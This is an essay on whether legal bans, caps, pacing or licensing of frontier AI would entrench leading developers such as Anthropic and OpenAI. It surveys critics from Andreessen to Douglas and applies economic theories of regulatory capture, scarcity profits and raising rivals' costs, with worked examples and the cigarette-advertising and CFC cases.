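# Would banning or capping advanced AI entrench the leading developers?

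## What is the objection, and who makes it?

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and a few politicians have proposed legal limits on how capable AI systems may become or how fast their developers may improve them. The proposals range from a permanent ban on superintelligence to rules that would only slow the leading companies down. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses people across most cognitive tasks, though some bills define it more broadly. One common objection is that, whether or not the dangers are real, a limit would protect the companies now in the lead, because rivals could no longer legally overtake them or could not afford to comply.

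An incumbent is a company already among the leaders of its market, which in this debate means a developer of the most capable AI models. A regulatory moat is a rule that protects incumbents by making it harder for others to enter the market or catch up. Entrenchment means that the leaders keep their position for a long time, whether or not anyone intended it. Regulatory capture, a narrower term, means that an industry shapes a rule, or the regulator itself, for its own benefit.

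Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States, train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They produce and improve these models in training runs, whose size they measure in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Few companies can pay for the largest runs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in an August 2026 post on X that AI tends to concentrate power "for reasons that have nothing to do with regulation", chiefly because capability keeps rising with computing power. A handful of firms would lead this market even without a limit, so critics of a ban or cap have to show that it would make their lead larger or make it last longer.

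Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough hardware can run or alter the model. Critics of limits often mean these open-weight models when they speak of rivals that a rule would shut out.

### Bans, caps, pacing and licences

A ban forbids anyone from building a stated kind of system. The signatories of the October 2025 superintelligence statement (reproduced in *The perpetual technological cage*) called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence and renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent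 American politician to call for an outright ban.

A cap is a limit on computing power or capability that no developer may exceed. Developers can keep working below the limit, and the leader reaches it first.

Pacing means slowing the rate of capability gains. Amodei made it the centre of a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", Amodei (2026) wrote; it means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. In July, employees of the leading labs, including senior executives, had already signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Outside the industry, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence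 until 2040. Its plan is also designed to spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Under a licensing system, only those approved by an authority may carry out an activity. The closest proposal from a leading company is Amodei's plan of June 2026, set out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers would have to submit any model above a threshold of computing power to a qualified third party, which would test it for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the model's release. A company that needs a favourable assessment before it may release a product is in much the same position as one that needs a licence, though Amodei did not call it that.

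Actual proposals mix these types. Sanders combined a ban with a pause, and Amodei's later legislative outline combines testing with speed limits. Any proposal may also include grandfathering, which exempts whatever existed before the rule took effect, such as models a company has already trained.

### Effect, motive and process

The objection contains three claims. The effect claim is that a ban or cap would preserve today's ranking of developers. The motive claim is that the leaders want limits for that reason. The process claim is that the leaders will write the rules, or supply the people who write them.

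Critics often fail to separate these claims. For example, *Anthropic Armageddon*, a September 2026 op-ed in the Washington Examiner, starts from Amodei's financial stake in the AI race and recommends some scepticism about his motivations. It then claims that more regulation would probably "entrench Anthropic while systematically undermining its competitors", and moves from there to regulatory capture. All three claims may be true, but Amodei's financial stake is directly relevant only to the one about his motives.

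A bad motive for backing a rule is weak evidence that the rule will have a bad effect. Executives know their own market and seldom lobby for rules that they expect to ruin them, but they can misjudge, and legislators change bills. SB 53, California's 2025 law on transparency in frontier AI, reserves its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Even if Anthropic backed the law purely to burden smaller rivals, a startup below that line escapes those duties. It escapes the rest only if it also stays below the law's computing threshold, since any developer that trains a model above it must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Judging whether the law entrenches anyone therefore requires looking at its text and at the companies on either side of the revenue line.

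Rules drafted in good faith can also hurt smaller firms. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later became the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, described one way this can happen in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Suppose legislators fix a threshold that catches only today's frontier models. As the frontier advances and computing power gets cheaper, ordinary models cross the same threshold within a few years, and the rule ends up covering smaller firms "that might lack the ability to comply".

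The claim about process is also separate from the claims about motive and effect. Leading companies might draft a rule that hurts their own business, because they fear the technology or want to head off something worse. A hostile legislature might, without the industry's help, stop every developer at its current level and so preserve the leaders' advantage. Process matters because it connects motive to effect. A company's selfish motive does little harm to competition if the company has no influence on the rule.

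The claims about effect, motive and process need different evidence. Testing the effect claim means comparing a proposal's wording with the structure of the market. The best evidence of motive is what companies do when a rule would cost them money. The best evidence about process is the record of who drafted a rule, who advises the regulator and who pays the advisers.

### 2023: Andreessen and Ng

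Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave the accusation its best-known form in June 2023. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) borrows a pattern that economists had named after American Prohibition, in which "Baptists" sincerely wanted alcohol banned and "bootleggers" made a fortune from the ban. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists honestly believe that the technology threatens humanity, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", safe from startups and open-source competition. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, "even when the Baptists are right".

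Andreessen's claim about the effect of regulation does not depend on bad faith among the reformers, but his evidence for it is thin. He offered one case, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis and which he said the big banks had co-opted. The banks that were "too big to fail" in 2008 have since grown much larger, but this does not show that the law caused their growth, and he did not compare it with what would have happened without the law. He granted that it is not enough to identify the actors and impugn their motives. A few paragraphs later, though, he questioned the motives of the believers and described professional safety researchers as people "paid to be doomers". His own motives could be questioned in the same way, since he invests in AI startups that gain from light rules.

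He was arguing against something like a licence. The bootleggers in his analogy stood to gain official approval. The essay also mentions a ban on AI development, among restrictions that he called bizarre and extreme, but he attributed it to the Baptists and answered it differently. He called their position unscientific because they could not say what would prove it wrong. His analogy also fits a ban awkwardly, because Prohibition's bootleggers profited by breaking the law, and their counterpart under an AI ban would be a company that trained forbidden models in secret.

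That autumn, Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" in an interview with The Australian Financial Review, which SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. He repeated the charge to the US Senate in late 2023, writing in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* that large companies had an interest in licensing and burdensome reporting rules because these would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He acknowledged that some people who promote fears of extinction are sincere.

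Ng also warned that heavy requirements on open-source software or on the development of AI technology would help to entrench today's big technology companies. This claim about effects can be true or false regardless of anyone's motives. He objected in particular to rules that measure a model's danger by the amount of computation behind it, which he compared to regulating electric motors by horsepower. Both strong and weak motors can go into weapons, so it is more sensible to regulate the weapons.

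Ng supported rules for large companies. He wanted duties to grow with a company's reach, so that a firm with 100 million users would face far more of them than a project with 100, and he wanted the largest platforms to open themselves to outside scrutiny. His position rested on a very low estimate of the danger. He multiplied three guesses (0.1%, 1% and 1%) to get a one-in-ten-million chance that a rogue AI would wipe out humanity within a century, and he presented the calculation as an illustration of method. Much of the disagreement over entrenchment comes from disagreement over the size of this risk. Anyone who accepts a figure close to Ng's will reject a burdensome limit even if it damages competition only slightly, while someone who puts the risk at several per cent might accept the same damage for the sake of safety.

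A critic on the left read the companies' behaviour in nearly the opposite way. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, noted in the institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI* that OpenAI's calls for regulation always carried a qualifier. OpenAI would ask for rules on artificial general intelligence, or on models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. West suspected the companies of wanting rules that would spare themselves and forestall bolder reform, whereas Ng suspected them of wanting rules that would burden their rivals, and neither critic was discussing a ban.

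### 2025: Ball and Sacks

Ball opposes early regulation even though he shares many of the advocates' premises. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he put the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90%. He also feared concentrated power, and said that an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us". He thought that widely available open-source systems might counter that danger, and that rules written too soon might cripple them. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said. He argued that a society that picks its institutions before it understands the technology may be stuck with them, and may bring about the outcome it feared. He was unsure even about open source, and said that it might turn out to be terrible.

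In his April 2025 paper, Ball argued against a single central regulator and against rules that apply to individual models based on computing thresholds. He proposed instead that the government authorise private certifying bodies, which would compete with one another. Developers who opted in would receive protection from liability for their customers' misuse of their models. None of this concerns a ban, though the worry about path dependency would apply to a permanent ban and, with less force, to one that has conditions for lifting it. Ball also supported some regulation. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later, after the first "reasoning" models had impressed him.

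By June 2026 the accusation had become a stock response to almost any rule, and he faced it himself. After he and a co-author argued in The New York Times for mandatory third-party safety audits of AI developers, the partisan newsletter dossier.today denounced the plan in *The Federal AI Moat* as "a textbook regulatory moat".

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was answering Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had shared an essay in which he described himself as "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's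 AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark said he found the attack "perplexing" and that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

Sacks was talking about state regulation. The state laws that Anthropic had supported by then were mainly transparency laws, which required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. These laws are further from a ban than licensing is, because a company that files its reports may still build whatever it likes.

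### 2026: the reactions to Amodei's essays

The June 2026 essay, which proposed aviation-style testing, gave the critics more to object to. On the left, an article in The New Republic took up the process claim. It argued that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talk about their products as almost mystical things, and that this talk, "genuine or not", lets them pose as the only people who understand the technology well enough to regulate it. Because the article allows that the talk may be genuine, its argument about process doesn't depend on their motives.

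The dispute with Sacks resumed in August. On the "All-In" podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker accused Amodei of wanting a world in which only Anthropic and the government decided who could use very powerful AI, and Sacks repeated the charge of capture. Sacks wrote that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait in line for approval and the United States would fall behind China. Kahn (2026) covered the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*.

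This adds a second claim about effects, which is in some tension with the first. If approvals delay every American developer, they delay Anthropic too, so they entrench it only if they hurt its domestic rivals more. Both claims could be true, but evidence of long approval queues would support only the one about China.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. He cited the exemptions in the California bills and a testing process that is stricter for frontier models than for others. He added that pacing, as Anthropic would prefer it, would restrain the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". Readers can check his claims about existing bills against their text, but nobody had yet written the pacing rule Anthropic would prefer. He described the exemption in SB 53 as complete, but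 the law spares smaller companies only the heavier duties.

Kahn agreed with Amodei on the main point. San Francisco's restaurants must follow many rules, which big chains probably comply with more easily than small owners do, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The example shows that a rule can favour large firms somewhat and still be worth having. It is a weaker guide to AI, because opening a restaurant costs very little compared with training a frontier model. AI also has only a handful of leading developers, so losing one challenger to paperwork might reduce competition more than losing some would-be restaurant owners does in a city.

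In his September essay, Amodei proposed slowing down. He asked frontier companies to give outside evaluators employee-like access, companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and governments to seek agreement abroad. He wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is awkward for his own defence, because a month earlier he had said that pacing would hurt the frontier labs' business interests and help challengers. The two statements are consistent if he meant that no leader would lose ground to another leader. On a plainer reading, he was saying that the leaders as a group would keep what they have, which is the effect claim.

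The most detailed reply from the right came from the conservative columnist Erick Erickson, whose *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) ran in The Alpena News, a Michigan newspaper. Erickson opened with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk airline, and went on to make all three claims:

- On effect, he argued that audits are a cost which a large company absorbs and a startup cannot. A federal approval process keyed to model size would let Anthropic through and stop the startups. The company with most to lose was Meta, whose open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, a gap that he expected to close "on its own unless Washington keeps it open".
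- On process, he expected the agency's experts to come from nonprofits that Anthropic's investors fund, and the evaluator to be METR, the testing organisation that Amodei had named. He quoted Sacks, by now out of government, who denied that METR was independent and said that the companies wanted to "form a cartel".
- On motive, he observed that people who own shares in Anthropic also pay for the movement that wants to regulate it. He added that the essay left out product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and would therefore cost Anthropic money.

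The funding ties are consistent with his reading, but equally consistent with investors who fear the technology and fund both a cautious developer and the campaigners. The effect claim has a different weakness. Erickson's immediate target was a voluntary slowdown with auditing, but his argument about startups concerns an approval process that he expected Congress to build. The aviation board was likewise a licensing authority. If Congress instead required the kind of pacing that Amodei described in August, Anthropic would slow first and Meta's four-month gap would shrink. Congress may well write something different, as Erickson's prediction requires, but that part of his argument depends mostly on his process claim.

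Critics on the left distrusted the same essay. The right had concluded from the companies' influence that there should be fewer rules, but the left wanted more regulation, written by somebody else. Timothy Noah (2026) put this most plainly in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*. He thought it foolish of Donald Trump to say that AI needs no regulation, and urged readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This is only the process claim, and it would not apply to a slowdown designed by independent officials. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread*, made a motive claim, calling the executives' apocalyptic talk "a misdirection play" and complaining that they cast themselves as passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent. In October, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the industry's request for an antitrust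 exemption as "a ruse" and offered their own structure for safety talks.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), asked for more than any of its predecessors. It listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Geoffrey Douglas responded on 3 December with *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), published on the conservative site The Patriot Post. He warned that regulators would not have to show an imminent danger to stop a company from developing a more powerful model, or even from using one internally. They could do so if the company had not met their standard for that level of capability.

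This is the closest any of these critics came to objecting to a limit on capability itself, but the power in question is conditional, somewhere between a licence and a cap, because a company that met the standard could go ahead. Douglas's main complaint, too, was about competence: if the developers understand only a fraction of what happens inside their models, as Amodei admits, the government "almost certainly doesn't understand it any better." The article's subtitle asks who would benefit most from the rules. That is a fair question, though a regulator that understood too little could err against Anthropic as easily as in its favour.

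From Andreessen to Douglas, the charge of entrenchment has been made against licences, reporting duties, audits and slowdowns, and hardly ever against a ban like the one Sanders proposed. Much of it depends on the cost of compliance or the favour of an approving agency. Neither applies directly to a ban, because a company cannot make a forbidden system lawful by spending more on lawyers. A critic of bans needs a different version of the effect claim, in which the prohibition itself preserves the ranking of the companies operating below the limit.

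Advocates of bans and caps reply that such limits would restrict the leading companies most, because those companies are closest to building what the rule forbids. They also argue that the limits would apply only to the largest training runs, leaving the ordinary work of startups and universities alone. Finally, they note that the companies that would supposedly benefit have opposed such limits. In November 2026, even while asking for speed limits, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

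## How can a restriction profit the companies it restricts?

A rule that forbids something normally costs money to the companies that obey it, but economists have described several ways it can make them money instead. Critics of AI limits draw on all of these, often without saying which one they mean. Each requires different conditions, and a ban on superintelligence meets some of those conditions much better than others.

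### Regulation that an industry acquires

Most talk of regulatory capture goes back to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Companies can't coerce people as the state can, so industries offer political parties votes and money in return for the use of that power. They can offer more than the public because voters who each lose a few dollars to a rule have little reason to learn about it, while the companies that collect the money have a strong reason to organise.

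Stigler listed four favours an industry may seek: cash, control over entry by new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine) and help fixing prices. He thought an industry would usually prefer control over entry to cash, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. His evidence included the federal deposit insurer, which had used its powers to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60%. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while the freight truckers carried grew immensely.

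One of Stigler's cases is a cap on trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight, and the railroads, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, influenced some of the limits. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Stigler compared the states and found that they allowed heavier four-wheel trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (so that trucks threatened the railroads less) and where the roads were good. These factors explained about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railroads gained from a cap that did not apply to them, so a critic who expects a cap on AI to enrich the companies that must obey it needs a further argument.

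Stigler also described limits on what an industry can get. Small companies carry more weight in politics than in the market, so they tend to receive more than their share of the benefits. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest got 3.8%. The revenue threshold in California's SB 53 similarly favors smaller companies. Stigler accepted that some regulation hurts the industry, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he considered such cases exceptional.

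His own tests only modestly support that generalisation. He tried to use an occupation's size and its concentration in cities to predict which states would license it early, but more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he acknowledged that the results were not robust. A ProMarket retrospective fifty years later put overclaiming first among the paper's five core weaknesses. Legal scholars still apply the theory to AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects that "the Googles and Facebooks of the world" will shape the rules meant to constrain them, because a badly designed rule has concentrated benefits and diffuse costs.

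AI fits the theory in one respect. Stigler conjectured that concentrated industries can put more resources into lobbying, and few industries are more concentrated than frontier AI. But he also expected organised opponents to delay or defeat an industry's request, and AI rules have such opponents, including Meta and Andreessen's venture capital firm. The theory is about who gets to write a rule, and it doesn't explain how a limit on an industry could raise that industry's profits.

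### Profits from scarcity

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock answered that question in 1975 while trying to explain why governments so often limited pollution directly when most economists recommended taxing it. According to Yohe's comment on their paper, also titled *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, their answer was that polluters prefer the limit and have the means to get their way.

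*The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* (Keohane, Revesz and Stavins, 1997) starts with many identical companies that compete until none earns more than its costs. The government then limits each company's pollution, and the companies can comply only by producing less. Total output falls and the price rises. Unless the limit is exceptionally severe, the new price exceeds the average cost of production, and every company earns a profit from the scarcity. Companies in a cartel would aim for the same result but be tempted to cheat, whereas here the government enforces the limits.

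A small example gives an idea of when a restriction is too severe to profit the companies it restricts. Two companies sell the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If each chooses the output that maximises its own profit, given what the other sells, both sell 30 units. The price is then 40, and each earns 30 × (40 − 10) = 900. Both would earn more if both sold less, but neither takes into account that its extra sales lower the price the other receives.

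If the government holds each company to a quota of *q* units, the price becomes 100 − 2*q*, and each company earns *q*(90 − 2*q*).

| Quota for each company | Price | Profit of each company |
|---|---|---|
| None (each sells 30) | 40 | 900 |
| 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 |
| 15 | 70 | 900 |
| 10 | 80 | 700 |
| 0 (total ban) | no sales | 0 |

Profit peaks at a quota of 22.5, where the two companies together sell what a monopolist would. Each company's profit, *q*(90 − 2*q*), equals the 900 it would earn without a limit when the quota is 15 or 30. Any quota between those leaves both companies better off than no limit, and any quota below 15 leaves them worse off. They might therefore lobby for a quota of 20 but fight a quota of 10. Customers would lose under either quota. At 22.5, the gap between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay shrinks by 787.5, while the companies together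 gain only 225.

The gain also depends on keeping others out. Suppose the quota is 15 per company, at which the two companies each earn their original 900, and a third company with the same costs enters without a quota. Its most profitable output is 30. The price falls from 70 to 40, the newcomer earns 900, and the two older companies earn 450 each, half of what they earned before it entered. Exemptions for smaller AI developers would also tend to reduce the leaders' profit, if customers accept the exempt companies' products as substitutes for the leaders'.

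Keohane and colleagues make the same point about pollution: the extra profits last only if something restricts entry. Governments have often restricted it by setting stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, or by grandfathering, which here means giving existing polluters free permits and making newcomers buy theirs. Airlines had a similar dispute. From 1968 the US government rationed peak-hour take-offs and landings at some of the busiest airports, and in 1986 the Federal Aviation Administration moved to let airlines keep and trade the slots they already held. The large carriers, which had most of the slots, supported the plan. Newer airlines such as People Express wanted a large share of the slots auctioned or raffled.

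Direct evidence that limits raise profits is scarce. Keohane and colleagues describe one study that found that federal limits on cotton dust in workplaces had raised the stock-market value of cotton producers, but a more comprehensive study of the same limits reached the opposite conclusion. Keohane and colleagues considered the theoretical arguments strong, but in 1997 they knew of no conclusive test.

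### Costs that fall harder on rivals

A company can also gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this tactic with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells cheaply until a smaller one gives up. The predator loses money at once, and faster than its victim because it sells more, in return for an uncertain gain later. Raising a rival's costs pays immediately because the rival cuts its output, so the larger company can charge more or take market share even if the rival never leaves the market. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

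The model has one dominant company and several small ones that take the market price as given. The dominant company profits if the rule raises the price at which it can sell its existing output by more than the rule raises its average cost. How much the price rises depends on the small companies' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) and on how much less customers buy when the price goes up.

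A similar test applies to the two companies in the quota example if a rule raises their costs instead of limiting their output. Suppose the rule adds 3 to the leader's unit cost and 12 to its rival's. The leader then sells 32 units and the rival 23, at a price of 45. The leader's profit rises from 900 to 1,024, even though it spends 96 on compliance, and the rival's falls to 529. If the rule adds 3 to both companies' unit costs, each company's profit falls to 841, and neither has a reason to want the rule. In this market, the leader gains only when its rival's unit cost rises by more than twice as much as its own.

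AI rules, by contrast, mostly impose fixed costs, because an audit or a safety report costs about the same however many people use the model. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that earlier theory had concentrated on variable costs. In the simple market above, a fixed cost doesn't change prices unless it drives a company out or keeps one from entering. Whether that helps the leaders depends on how weak the excluded company is.

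If a small third company with a unit cost of 30 competes with the two leaders, it earns about 56 and each leader earns about 756. An audit fee of 60 takes 8% of a leader's profit but more than the small company's entire profit, so the small company closes, and the leaders then earn 840 each after paying the fee. If the third company is instead as efficient as the leaders, all three earn about 506. Only a fee above 506 would make it close, and the other two would then keep less than 394 each, which is less than they earned with the competitor and no fee. Erickson's complaint that audits crush startups therefore makes sense for startups that barely break even, but it explains much less well how the cost of an audit could hold back Meta, which he named as the company with most to lose.

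Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory, takes a middle position. He accepts that a rule may do good on balance and still harm competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies are far better able than small innovators to bear the cost of proving that a new drug is safe and effective. The Dodd-Frank Act was meant to make banks safer, but its costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. Those exits support Andreessen's use of the law better than the evidence he cited, the growth of the biggest banks. Ball's warning about fixed computing thresholds also fits Peltzman's position.

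Companies do sometimes lobby for rules that would give them an advantage over competitors. In the 1980s, when the government phased lead out of petrol through tradable permits, firms with large refineries that could remove lead cheaply supported the programme, while small refiners went to court to stop or delay it. But Keohane and colleagues also cite a study of votes on water pollution law, which found that legislators with a paper producer in their district voted against controls whether or not that producer stood to gain on its competitors. Companies may oppose a rule that would help them because they cannot predict how an agency will apply it. A company's position on an AI ban is therefore imperfect evidence of whether the ban would help or hurt it.

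### Who sells on Sunday?

Andreessen took his Baptists and bootleggers from Bruce Yandle, who wrote about them while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Yandle had joined the government in 1976 hoping to teach regulators some economics, but he found that many already knew it, and that people in the regulated industries were sometimes afraid he would get a costly rule abolished. He concluded that industries often want protection from competition and technological change, and that a well-constructed regulation can provide it while appearing to serve only the public.

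*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) uses the example of Sunday closing laws, which shut bars and liquor stores one day a week. Baptists lobbied for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers supported them too, because the laws shut their competitors, and regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer. A moral campaign makes such a rule respectable, and the people who profit from it supply resources that politicians need.

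The law restricted the bars, which lost a day's trade, while bootleggers sold a substitute that the law did not reach. If governments banned superintelligence, the frontier developers would be in the position of the bars. The bootlegger could as easily be a developer in a country that had not joined the ban as a company training in secret.

Yandle added a reason to doubt that such protection lasts. Companies ask for rules that suit the technology they expect to use, but the technology then changes. AT&T's telephone monopoly relied on wires. Once microwave and satellite links had overtaken these, the rules that had protected the company kept it out of better businesses. AI developers change their methods every year or two, so a rule that favours a leader's present way of working may not favour it for long. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his bootleggers-and-Baptists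 idea "perhaps novel but crude". It helps explain why a coalition forms, but it doesn't establish what each member would gain.

### Saving the cost of a race

A limit can also raise companies' profits by stopping them from spending money to take profit from each other. Suppose each of the two companies that earn 900 can spend 200 on advertising that attracts nobody new to the product but shifts 300 of profit from its competitor to itself. A company that advertises alone earns 1,000 and leaves the other with 600. If both advertise, the campaigns cancel out and each earns 700. Each company is better off advertising whatever the other does, so both advertise, though both would earn more if the law stopped them. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma. The gain from the limit doesn't depend on a shortage, a price rise or harm to a weaker rival.

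This is the most plausible way an AI ban could profit the companies it binds. Part of what developers spend on the next model may work like the advertising. One company releases a better system and wins customers, then another releases a better one some months later and the customers move back. If all the spending were like that, the leaders would welcome a law that ended it. Amodei's remark that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage is consistent with this.

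But better models also do work that earlier ones could not, and bring in customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. A developer gains from a halt only if it saves more by not racing than it expected to earn from the systems it gives up. A company that expects to win will value those systems highly, while one that is falling behind or running short of money may prefer a halt.

The race can also benefit the leader. Salop and Scheffman include research races among the ways of raising rivals' costs. Similarly, when the most efficient company spends more on advertising, the others have to match its effect at greater expense. If the leading AI developers are using the size of their training runs to wear down weaker competitors, a limit on training would take that tactic away from them.

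### Products that nobody sells yet

The quota example assumes that the government restricts something customers already buy, whereas a ban on superintelligence would restrict investment in products that do not yet exist. Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors could still sell their present models to as many customers as they liked, so the ban would create no shortage of those models and no scarcity profit. In terms of the example, each company would keep its 900 and lose the chance of a much larger market later.

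The same is true of a cap on the size of training runs. To reproduce the quota, a government would have to ration the computing power that companies use to answer their customers' requests. Prices would then rise, and the developers might well profit if their ration was generous enough and newcomers got none.

A ban on better systems could still help the sellers of existing ones, because a model loses much of its value when a better one replaces it. If the replacement is illegal, the old model can be sold for longer. The leaders would keep more of that benefit the longer followers take to match their models' quality. If followers catch up quickly, competition would pass most of the benefit on to customers.

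Frontier developers also have an unusual amount to lose from a restriction. Keohane and colleagues observe that barriers to growth benefit established companies with no plans to expand, while companies with ambitious plans relative to their existing business prefer weaker barriers. A utility that expects to run the same power stations for thirty years can easily accept a rule against new ones. But a rule against far more capable AI would hurt a company that has raised money on the promise of building it, even if the rule also protected the company's current sales.

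### Cigarette advertising in 1971

The American ban on broadcast cigarette advertising, which took effect in 1971, comes closest to a natural test of the racing argument. Companies could still sell the same cigarettes, but they lost their main way of competing for smokers. Broadcasts had carried about 70% of the industry's advertising messages.

Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, treated the ban as a quasi-experiment, comparing several measures of competition before and after it, and concluded that it had reduced competition. He also found a significant increase in the industry's profits, according to Iwasaki and Tremblay (2009), in *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency*. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) estimated supply and demand together and found that advertising had no significant effect on the total demand for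 cigarettes before or after 1971, but had stimulated competition before the ban. The prisoners' dilemma explanation depends on this result, which implies that the companies were mostly paying to take smokers from each other.

Studies of share prices disagree about whether the ban raised profits. If investors had expected it to, tobacco shares should have risen on news that it was coming. According to Iwasaki and Tremblay, Mitchell and Mulherin (1988) used this method and reached a conclusion similar to Eckard's, but follow-up studies by Johnson and colleagues (1991) and Lamdin (1999) found that the ban had not improved the industry's performance.

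Iwasaki and Tremblay tried to settle the matter with a different measure. They took yearly figures for the whole industry from 1963 to 2002, estimated the cheapest mix of labour, capital, materials and marketing that could have produced each year's sales, and compared it with what the companies had spent. A ban might have made the companies less efficient by taking away a useful tool, or more efficient by ending wasteful rivalry. The second effect was stronger. Under the advertising restrictions, the industry's spending generally moved closer to the cheapest mix, and Iwasaki and Tremblay concluded that cigarette producers had benefited.

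They argue that efficiency is less sensitive than profits or share prices to other events of the period. But forty yearly observations of one industry leave room for other explanations, and an obvious one involves anti-smoking commercials. Broadcasters carried these from 1968 to 1970 under a rule that required them to air both sides of a controversy. Cigarette consumption per person fell by an average of 2.6% a year in those three years, faster than before. Once the cigarette advertisements ended, broadcasters no longer had to air the anti-smoking commercials, and smoking per person rose slightly. Some of the companies' gain may therefore have come from facing less anti-smoking publicity, a benefit no AI developer would get from a ban on superintelligence.

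The case also separates whether a restriction profits companies from whether it serves the public, two questions that the debate about AI tends to merge. Tremblay and Tremblay (1999), in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*, argued that an advertising ban reduces competition, which raises the price of cigarettes, and that people smoke less as a result. If they are right, the ban served public health partly through the same higher prices that benefited the cigarette companies. An advocate of AI limits could accept a good deal of entrenchment on similar grounds.

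Losing advertising can hurt newcomers more than established brands, which people already know. *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* reports some evidence of this from Quebec, where older, better-known cereals had a greater market share under a ban on advertising to children, at the expense of newer ones. An AI startup makes its name mainly by releasing a model that is better or cheaper than people expected. A ban on superintelligence would still allow this below the prohibited level, so it would put startups at a similar disadvantage only if the law set that level close to what the leaders already sell.

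### DuPont and the end of CFCs

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is a closer parallel in one respect, because governments later banned the product itself. CFCs, common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, were destroying the ozone layer, and in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 governments agreed to restrict their production and use. The largest producers, DuPont and Imperial Chemical Industries, supported a ban, largely because they were best able to develop substitutes, according to research that Keohane and colleagues cite.

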